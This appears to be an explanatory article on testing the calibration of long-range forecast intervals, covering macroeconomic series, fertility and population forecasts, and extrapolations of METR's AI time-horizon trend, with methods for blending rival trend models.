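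The three models differ in how long they assume shocks last. MW0 assumes that shocks fade quickly. Its central forecast is the record's average, as in the independent-years model, but it bases its interval width on the slow swings instead of the yearly scatter, so a record that wanders for decades gets wider intervals. MW1 assumes that shocks never fade.

With MWd, an analyst doesn't have to decide whether the record drifts. A parameter *d* sets how long shocks last. They fade quickly when *d* is 0 and never fade when it is 1. In between, they fade more and more slowly as time passes. At *d* = 0.4, whatever remains of a shock after ten years shrinks by only about a third over the next ten. In an autoregressive model with persistence 0.9, it would shrink by about two thirds. MWd starts with eight equally likely values of *d* from −0.4 to 1, weights each by how well it fits the slow swings,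 and uses those weights to combine the eight forecasts.

Lunsford and West sorted the series by persistence. They treated 92 as stationary, including growth in GDP per person, inflation and population growth. The other 44 were interest rates, real exchange rates and ratios of investment to GDP, whose shocks last much longer. Each series went through the test twice, once with a growing window and once with a 48-year one. These are the median coverage rates, which should be 68%:

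| Model | Stationary: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Non-stationary: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| MW0 | 64% | 58% | 49% | 35% | 22% | 12% |
| Autoregressive | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| MWd | 73% | 67% | 58% | 56% | 39% | 33% |
| MW1 | 77% | 86% | 92% | 63% | 61% | 64% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

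At 10 and 25 years, the autoregressive model and MWd do well for stationary series, and the random walk does well for non-stationary ones. Coverage in the first four rows falls as the horizon grows, probably because slow shifts in the average don't cancel out over longer periods the way yearly ups and downs do.

Coverage rates can vary widely even when their median is near 68%. For non-stationary series at 25 years, the random walk's median coverage rate is 72%, but a quarter of its coverage rates are below 39%. Lunsford and West still call it tolerably calibrated at that horizon because its PIT values were spread fairly evenly.

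At 50 years, no model was well calibrated for either kind of series. MWd came closest for stationary series, yet half of its coverage rates lie outside the range from 32% to 81%. Chance explains part of that spread. Each series provides the equivalent of only three independent forecasts, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have half of its rates outside a range from roughly 50% to 86%. The low end of MWd's range is well below 50%, which suggests that its intervals are too narrow. But the 92 series aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than 92 independent series would.

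### Wider intervals that still scored well

To compare widths across series with different units, Lunsford and West divided each model's average width by that of the independent-years model for the same series, and did the same for interval scores. These are the medians for the stationary series, where a value of 1 means equal to the independent-years model:

| Model | Width: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Score: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
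|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MW0 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Autoregressive | 1.42 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| MWd | 1.56 | 1.73 | 1.82 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| MW1 | 2.73 | 5.75 | 9.98 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 3.41 |
| Random walk | 6.64 | 14.25 | 24.12 | 3.15 | 4.99 | 8.31 |

At ten years, the independent-years model had the narrowest intervals of the six in 88% of cases, but its 68% intervals contained only half the outcomes. MW0 has the same central forecasts, so its better coverage (64%) comes entirely from its wider intervals. The extra width did not worsen its score, nor did it worsen the scores of the autoregressive model or MWd at 10 and 25 years.

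The near-tie in scores doesn't favour the independent-years model. At the 68% level, the penalty for a miss is only 6.25 per unit of distance outside the interval. If errors are normal, an interval that claims 68% coverage but contains only 50% of outcomes has an expected score only about 6% worse than the correct one. A user who relies on the 68% would notice that shortfall long before it made much difference to the score.

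The non-stationary series give a harder choice:

| Model | Width: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Score: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MW0 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.22 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Autoregressive | 2.18 | 3.70 | 5.28 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| MWd | 2.38 | 3.80 | 5.16 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| MW1 | 2.49 | 5.38 | 10.47 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Random walk | 2.91 | 6.46 | 12.25 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

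At ten years the random walk has the best coverage and the best median score, and it scored best in 48% of cases. At 25 years MWd has the best median score, although its 68% intervals contain only 39% of outcomes. The random walk's intervals are about 70% wider than MWd's and its median score is about 10% worse, but it scores best in more individual cases than any other model (27%, against 23% for MWd). Lunsford and West don't regard the random walk's scores as materially worse. The random walk is the better choice for someone who needs the stated probability to hold, but someone whose losses grow with interval width has a case for MWd.

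### What this means for GDP and population

Lunsford and West (2024), in *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, also give coverage for each variable. For quantities that grow, this amounts to a direct test of the drifting trend with constant average growth, against a version in which above-average growth tends to persist for a while. Median coverage of the 68% intervals was:

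| Quantity | Constant average growth: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Persistent growth: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 65% | 70% | 43% | 70% | 72% | 58% |
| Labour productivity | 56% | 58% | 57% | 63% | 59% | 58% |
| Consumer prices | 48% | 32% | 20% | 79% | 67% | 53% |
| Population | 28% | 24% | 15% | 70% | 67% | 55% |

The plain drifting trend is adequate for GDP per person up to 25 years ahead, but it fails badly for population even at ten. Growth in GDP per person hardly carries over from one year to the next (median persistence 0.24), but population growth does (0.81), so a decade of unusual population growth is far more likely than independent yearly shocks would suggest. Letting population growth drift freely as a random walk makes the intervals too wide. Its 68% intervals contained 88% of outcomes at ten years and 94% at 25.

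### Fertility fifteen years ahead

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted through her life. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, tested five models of it on 144 populations, with origins in 1995, 2000 and 2006 and forecasts up to fifteen years ahead:

- NeuralTFR, a small neural network that learns from the pooled histories of 230 countries and territories.
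- A spline regression, which relates future fertility to its current level and recent changes, with slopes that vary with the level.
- A linear regression on the same inputs.
- BayesTFR, the Bayesian model behind the United Nations' projections.
- A drift model, which extends each country's own recent trend.

NeuralTFR, the spline and BayesTFR all had pooled coverage close to the stated 80% and 95%. NeuralTFR's interval scores were 6–7% better than BayesTFR's on average over the fifteen years.

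Splitting the tests by starting fertility and by horizon revealed a problem with BayesTFR's 80% intervals in populations that started between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman. The intervals were narrower than those of NeuralTFR and the spline but scored worse, and their coverage fell as the horizon grew, to about 63% in years 11 to 15.

Width was only part of the problem with BayesTFR's 80% intervals. Over the fifteen years, 19.6% of outcomes in this group fell below them, when 10% should have. BayesTFR assumes that fertility eventually moves towards a long-term level, which it estimates partly from countries where fertility has already recovered. At the three origins, it forecast a rise for populations below about 1.66 and a fall for those above. In the data, the dividing line was about 1.5, so the model forecast recovery in some populations where fertility kept falling. A small error of this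 kind hardly matters in year two, but it accumulates over longer horizons.

The evidence on scores is weaker than the evidence on coverage. Averaged over all fifteen years, NeuralTFR's score advantage in this group was 0.058 births per woman for the 80% intervals, with a confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.139. BayesTFR scored slightly better for the 95% intervals, but that difference is also inconclusive. Ciganda and colleagues warn that their calculation treats populations as independent, which understates the uncertainty.

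Their spline regression shows even more clearly how an average can hide poor calibration in the far years. Its coefficients can vary by forecast year, and a penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring years. The choice of penalty barely affected the validation loss, a proper score for the whole set of percentiles on data held back from fitting, which was only 0.6% worse with no penalty. But for populations starting below 1.5 births per woman, 80% intervals for years 11 to 15 contained 79.6% of outcomes with the chosen penalty and 61.8% without one. The validation forecasts ran only ten years ahead and pooled all populations, so the loss could hardly have reflected this drop in coverage.

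The information that improves a forecast also changes with the horizon. Ciganda and colleagues replaced each country's recent history with a flat line at its latest value and ran NeuralTFR again. The model's loss rose by about 10% in the first two forecast years and by almost nothing in year fifteen. The recent trend helps predict next year's fertility, while the distant forecast depends almost entirely on the current level.

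Even a separate result for year fifteen depends on which calendar year that was. Of the cases that started with fertility below 1.5, 60 had higher fertility fifteen years later, but 31 of those have since dropped below their starting level. Several recoveries peaked in 2015 or 2021, just as the test periods that began in 2000 and 2006 ended, which made models that predicted recovery look better than they were.

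### Published population forecasts

All of these tests use forecasts reconstructed after the fact. Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, instead checked intervals that forecasters had published for France, the Netherlands and Norway.

The Dutch statistical office's forecast from 2000 gave 67% intervals for the total population. The actual population was outside them for some years until 2011, then inside them up to 2019. As with the Australian visitor forecasts, whether the intervals contain the actual figure depends on the year checked.

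A data problem can spoil a forecast's near years most, as it did in France. A European research project called Uncertain Population of Europe (UPE) started its French forecast from a 2003 population that was 467,000 too low, according to later estimates. The intervals for the first few years were narrow, so the error was large relative to them. Keilman evaluated the forecast with a score that ranks normal forecasts in the same way as the log score. When he shifted the intervals up by 467,000, the score for 2005 fell from 49.6 to 5.2, but the score for 2019 fell only from 2.0 to about 1.7.

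Norway has two forecasts to compare, both with 80% intervals. One started from 1996 and the other, the UPE forecast, from 2003. Both ran too low from about 2005, when far more workers than expected arrived from the European Union's new member states. Keilman's scores imply these approximate widths and misses, as percentages of the expected population:

| Forecast | Year checked | Years ahead | Width | Miss | Interval score |
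|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1996 | 2011 | 15 | 9% | 1.4% | 0.231 |
| From 1996 | 2018 | 22 | 15% | 4.2% | 0.564 |
| From 2003 (UPE) | 2018 | 15 | 6.5% | 4.5% | 0.513 |

At fifteen years, the older, wider forecast has less than half the newer one's score (lower is better). For 2018, the newer one scores slightly better. Neither comparison is fair. The first uses the same horizon, but high immigration filled only about the last six years of the older forecast and nearly all of the newer one. The second uses the same year, but the newer forecast had seven more years of data. With so few forecast origins, an analyst can't separate the effect of the horizon from that of events in the period.

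Keilman nevertheless judges the UPE forecast better because its intervals were sharper. That judgment relies on a modified interval score, which penalizes a unit of distance outside the interval as much as a unit of width, instead of ten times as much. The modified score isn't proper, because narrowing an interval always reduces the width penalty by more than it raises the expected penalty for misses. A forecaster would therefore score best by publishing a single number with no range. The ordinary scores don't show a clear winner.

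The components of a population forecast also lose accuracy at different rates. Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, evaluated a forecast for Norway for 2003 to 2023. Net migration was always harder to forecast than births or deaths. Beyond twenty years, the forecast distributions for births appeared to lose accuracy much faster than those for deaths at given ages. An interval for total population can therefore be about right at ten years and too narrow at thirty because a different component has become the main source of error. School and pension planners need separate checks because they depend on different age groups.

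Reliability can also change with the date the forecast was made. *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (King, 2015) compared official US forecasts from the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s with what followed. According to the Mercatus Center's summary, the errors were roughly unbiased until 2000, then increasingly made the pension system's finances look better than they were, partly because the actuaries expected higher death rates than occurred. The stated uncertainty intervals also became less accurate. A table that splits results only by horizon would mix the more accurate periods with the less accurate ones, so a long record of forecasts also needs a split by the date the forecast was made.

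## When the far horizon cannot be tested

Lunsford and West had 150 years of data and still couldn't establish much about coverage 50 years ahead. Other records are shorter than the forecasts people want from them, so no test forecast at that distance is possible. For example, the best-known record of trends in AI capability starts in 2019, and people use it to forecast into the 2030s.

### METR's time horizon

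METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes this record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the system completes half the time. This time horizon is a length of task, unlike a forecast horizon, which is a number of years ahead.

METR timed skilled professionals on a set of software tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For 29% of the 228 tasks there was no usable time, so an expert's estimate took its place, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

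log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The odds of success are even for a two-hour task, two to one for a one-hour task and four to one (80%) for a 30-minute task. The system's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI system from August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons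 of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's trend is a straight line through the logarithms of the systems' time horizons, plotted against their release dates. This means the horizons grow exponentially, and in 2025 METR found that they doubled about every seven months.

A forecast made at the end of 2025 for the middle of 2032 has a horizon of six and a half years. To test a trend model at that horizon, an analyst would have to forecast from the middle of 2019, when the record contained one system, GPT-2.

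### Four trends that agree about the past

In early 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's data up to December 2025 with a Bayesian model borrowed from exam scoring. The model estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each task. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly. Ability then follows one of four trends over time:

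- **Linear:** ability rises at a constant rate, so the time horizon grows exponentially.
- **Quadratic:** ability accelerates, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.
- **Power-law:** ability can accelerate or slow down, depending on a fitted exponent.
- **Saturating:** ability follows an S-curve towards a ceiling.

All four fitted the data about equally well. They gave very different dates for the future, shown here for a 50% success rate:

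| Trend | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – Oct 2033 | 2.3 years |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 – Mar 2032 | 3.7 years |
| Power-law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 | 4.1 years |

The saturating trend almost never reaches either threshold. (The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which has linked it to AI that could automate coding.)

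The linear trend has the narrowest interval, but the data don't show that it is the better model. Its interval is narrower than the quadratic's partly because it assumes that the acceleration is exactly zero, while the quadratic estimates acceleration as a third parameter. Steeper trends usually give narrower date intervals, but the quadratic's interval is wider even though its trend is much steeper in 2030.

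The evidence that the four trends fit equally well was that their leave-one-out scores differed by at most about six points. A leave-one-out score measures how well a model fills gaps in the record, where all four trends take nearly the same values.

The reanalysis also fitted a trend in which the time horizon becomes infinite on some future date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. Comparing the prior with the fitted distribution is a useful check for any Bayesian forecast that cannot be tested. If the two are nearly the same, the interval mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions.

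The date at which a trend reaches a threshold depends on whether the threshold is in clock time or working time. The linear trend, which doubles every 4.3 months, reaches a one-month time horizon in September 2028. Extending it back to December 2025 gives a time horizon of about 3.5 hours if a month means 720 clock hours, or about 50 minutes if it means 167 working hours. METR measured nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the dates probably refer to clock time. A threshold of 125 working years, or about 250,000 hours, is less than a quarter of 125 clock years, and the linear trend would reach it about nine months sooner.

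### Why all the intervals are too narrow

The reanalysis includes a warning that all its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as known exactly. Those times are quite uncertain, and METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's own analysis. The intervals for the time horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in human times could shift all the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months on the linear trend. A 10% error in the doubling time would add about eight months by 2032. Omitting the uncertainty in human times therefore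 has a real effect, but a smaller one than the gap of two and a half years between the linear and quadratic trends. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

The fitted curve adds more uncertainty. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to about 7 hours. A trend model that treats the 12 hours as a direct observation ignores this uncertainty.

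A researcher connected with METR replied to the reanalysis that METR's record goes back to GPT-2. The researcher expected the other trends to fit the early years badly, leaving the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power-law as the best candidates. When the reanalysis added the older systems, the scores still differed by only about three points. But a single smooth trend struggled to fit a visible kink in 2024, so the scores may be close partly because all the trends fit the longer record poorly.

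The reanalysis also estimated that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too high, because hard tasks of a given length lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR accepted that reasoning, but his similar Bayesian model gave 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the experts' time estimates for real differences in difficulty. The disagreement is unresolved, but it mainly affects the level of the trend. The date when the linear trend reaches a 125-year time horizon moves by 1.7 years depending on the definition of 80% success.

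### Eight curves tested up to a year ahead

No test forecast can reach 2032 yet, but short ones are possible. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared eight curves on four measures of AI progress, including METR's time horizon. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date. Epoch AI made test forecasts with a growing window of data. The main comparison used errors up to six months ahead, and the longest used errors up to twelve.

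Three of the four measures had accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines fitted those three best, one for reasoning systems, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier kinds of system. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning systems. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed, had not accelerated.

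This is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024. It is weaker evidence for choosing between the linear and quadratic trends for 2032, because the curve that did best is a straight line from the arrival of reasoning systems. A single jump to a faster pace and a continuing acceleration look much alike over two years. Several accelerating curves also did nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate.

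The comparison tested only central forecasts, without intervals, so it could not measure coverage. Having the smallest error at six months doesn't show how uncertain a curve's forecast should be at six years. For METR's measure, the tests began in January 2024, which leaves room for only two separate twelve-month windows. An analyst could use the errors to build intervals up to a year ahead, but not for 2032, because there are no errors at that distance.

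### Disputes about exponential growth

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau fits METR's data as well as exponential growth does. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading systems released up to November 2025, and its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying system and one for reasoning. In this model, growth looks exponential as long as a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, but it ends without further breakthroughs.

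Ge and colleagues' S-curve had much smaller errors than METR's exponential, but the comparison is weak. They measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting. They also measured them in the time horizon itself, where the few longest horizons account for nearly all of the error, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

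The S-curve has since failed. This kind of curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the inflection point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can hardly have been much above four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. It later estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower limit is above the ceiling. METR had warned that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings, so the failure of one S-curve doesn't rule out a higher ceiling.

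Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, and say they don't challenge the exponential growth. They estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose underlying ability improved steadily would seem to improve suddenly as its time horizon rose from 2 to 30 minutes.

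The shape of the forecast trend depends partly on how difficulty rises with task length, and nobody has measured that beyond about 30 hours. The 125-year threshold is at least 8,000 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the roughly straight relationship found so far. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing measure of capability has equal-sized units, as the Celsius scale does, so a claim that capability is "improving exponentially" has no clear meaning. This objection is weaker against a forecast of METR's own measure, as long as readers don't take it for a forecast of capability in general.

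### Which forecasts have held so far

In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

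A simple calculation shows which growth rates this supports. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. One year later, these doubling times would give:

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Time horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's 2025 trend | 16 hours |
| 4.3 months | Linear trend in the reanalysis | 33 hours |
| 3.6 months | Latest reported rate | 48 hours |

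METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so an estimate of one working week, about 40 hours, would have a range of 20 to 80 hours. The seven-month rate looks too slow, and the data can't distinguish between the other two rates. Their forecasts diverge by a factor of only about 1.45 a year, so they would take nearly two years to differ by a factor of two.

The 3.6-month doubling time is just below the reanalysis's 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which slightly favours the accelerating trends. But the interval was too narrow according to the reanalysis itself, and METR has since changed its tasks.

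Forecasters also published their expectations in advance. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure is near the upper end of her range. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and that rate has held. The same post expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which hasn't happened yet.

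These are all forecasts of METR's measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of it with records of the research tasks that employees give to AI inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In its new tasks, METR asked AI systems to design evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. A trend can be accurate for tasks that a computer can mark and badly wrong for a company's ordinary work, so a forecast interval for METR's measure is no guide to when AI will be able to do a particular job.

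The one-month threshold would be the next real test of the linear and quadratic trends. Reaching it before March 2028 would contradict the linear trend's interval, and not reaching it by October 2028 would contradict the quadratic's. If the threshold means 720 hours, though, the test may never take place, because METR would need tasks that take a person more than four working months and reliable measurements of how long people take to do them.

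### Combining the trends

When the data can't choose between models, an analyst can spread probability over several of them and publish one interval. Let each model k have weight wₖ, central forecast μₖ and variance σₖ², with the weights adding up to 1. The blended distribution has mean μ = Σwₖμₖ, and

total variance = Σwₖσₖ² + Σwₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The Σwₖσₖ² term is the average variance within the models, and the Σwₖ(μₖ − μ)² term is the variance between their central forecasts.

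For the 125-year dates with equal weights, the combined mean is December 2030. If each model's dates are roughly normal, its standard deviation is the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92:

| Trend | Standard deviation (years) | Variance | Distance from the combined mean (years) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.35 | +1.56 | 2.42 |
| Quadratic | 0.94 | 0.88 | −1.03 | 1.06 |
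| Power-law | 1.04 | 1.09 | −0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.77 | | 1.25 |

The total variance is 0.77 + 1.25 = 2.02, so the standard deviation is 1.42 years and the 95% interval is 3.92 × 1.42 = 5.6 years wide. The linear trend's own interval was 2.3 years wide.

The 5.6-year width is a rough figure, because a blend of three distributions with different centres isn't bell-shaped. The blend's 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are about 4.7 years apart, from around October 2028 to the middle of 2033, which is still twice the linear trend's width.

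Disagreement between the trends accounts for 62% of the variance at this threshold, compared with 47% at the one-month threshold, which is several years nearer. The choice of model matters more at longer horizons, where tests are no longer available. David Draper, who described this way of splitting forecast variance in 1995, found a larger share, about 80%, in the oil-price example.

None of this includes the saturating trend. If it gets a quarter of the weight, about a quarter of the probability goes to "never", and the 95% interval has no upper limit. Even a weight of 3% removes the upper limit. It is then better to publish the probability of reaching the threshold by a given year.

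### Setting the weights

Equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on which models are on the list. The quadratic and power-law trends both accelerate in this record, so equal weights on three trends give acceleration a probability of two thirds. Adding another accelerating curve would raise that to three quarters without any new evidence about AI.

The effect on the answer is large. The table uses smooth distributions that match each trend's mean and interval, and gives the saturating trend no chance of reaching 125 years:

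| Weights | Mean date | 95% width (total variance) | Chance of reaching 125 years by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only | July 2032 | 2.3 years | under 1% |
| Quadratic and power-law, half each | Mar 2030 | 4.0 years | 80% |
| Linear, quadratic and power-law, a third each | Dec 2030 | 5.6 years | 53% |
| Linear a half, quadratic and power-law a quarter each | May 2031 | 5.6 years | 40% |
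| All four, a quarter each | none | no upper limit | 40% |

Stacking picks the weights that give the blend the best total log score on held-out outcomes, using the probability density that each model gave to each outcome. Suppose that in six tests out of ten, model A gave the outcome a density of 0.4 and model B gave it 0.2, and that in the other four A gave 0.1 and B gave 0.2. The best weight on A is 80%. It would be 50% if A had done better in five of the tests, and 100% if A had done better in seven. One test result moves the weight by 20 or 30 points, so stacked weights from a short record are mostly noise. This is a common reason for preferring equal weights.

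Stacking the AI trends has a more serious problem than noise, because neither kind of score shows which trend will be right in 2032. Stacking on leave-one-out scores would favor the trend that best fills gaps between existing systems, and stacking on test forecasts would favor the one that does best a few months ahead. Exponentiating the scores to get weights would be worse still, because a six-point lead would become odds of about 400 to 1 on data that, according to the reanalysis, cannot distinguish the trends.

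That leaves judgement, based on arguments from outside the record, and the weight on a trend then means the probability that the coming years will follow it. In a note on METR's site, one of the original paper's main authors accepts that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, since a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, but he says much depends on when and how fast. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one parameter, for how the difficulty of each successive doubling changes, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. By contrast, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow once companies spend a sizeable share of their computing on reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent gain. An analyst who uses such weights should state them and show the result for at least one other reasonable set.

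### Does pooling make intervals too wide?

There is a serious objection to blending distributions. If every model is already calibrated, the blend is too wide.

Suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each normal with variance 1. One forecaster knows the first part, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each forecaster's 90% intervals are 4.65 wide and contain 90% of outcomes. An equal blend of the two distributions has 90% intervals that are 5.1 wide on average and contain about 96% of outcomes. The blend's centre is more accurate than either forecaster's because it uses what both know, so intervals 4.0 wide around it would be enough to contain 90%. The blend's intervals are wider than that because blending counts the forecasters' different knowledge as extra uncertainty.

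One remedy is to average the limits of the intervals. For the 125-year dates, this gives an interval from about September 2029 to the end of 2032. Its width of 3.4 years is the average of the three widths, so it is not widened to account for the disagreement between the centres. The remedy suits forecasters who hold different information about the same future.

The three AI trends use the same data and disagree because they assume different things about acceleration. They can't all be calibrated. The linear and quadratic intervals overlap only from June 2031 to March 2032. If each had a 95% chance of containing the true date, there would be at least a 90% chance that the date fell within those nine months, and the record doesn't justify that much precision. At least one of the two intervals must be badly overconfident, and the blended interval is wider to allow for not knowing which.

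When test forecasts exist, an analyst can recalibrate the blend to remove any excess width and doesn't have to settle the question by argument. Here, test forecasts exist only up to about a year ahead. For 2032, the choice between 3.4 and 4.7 years depends on whether the trends are complementary sources of information or rival assumptions, and the case for treating them as rival assumptions is much stronger.
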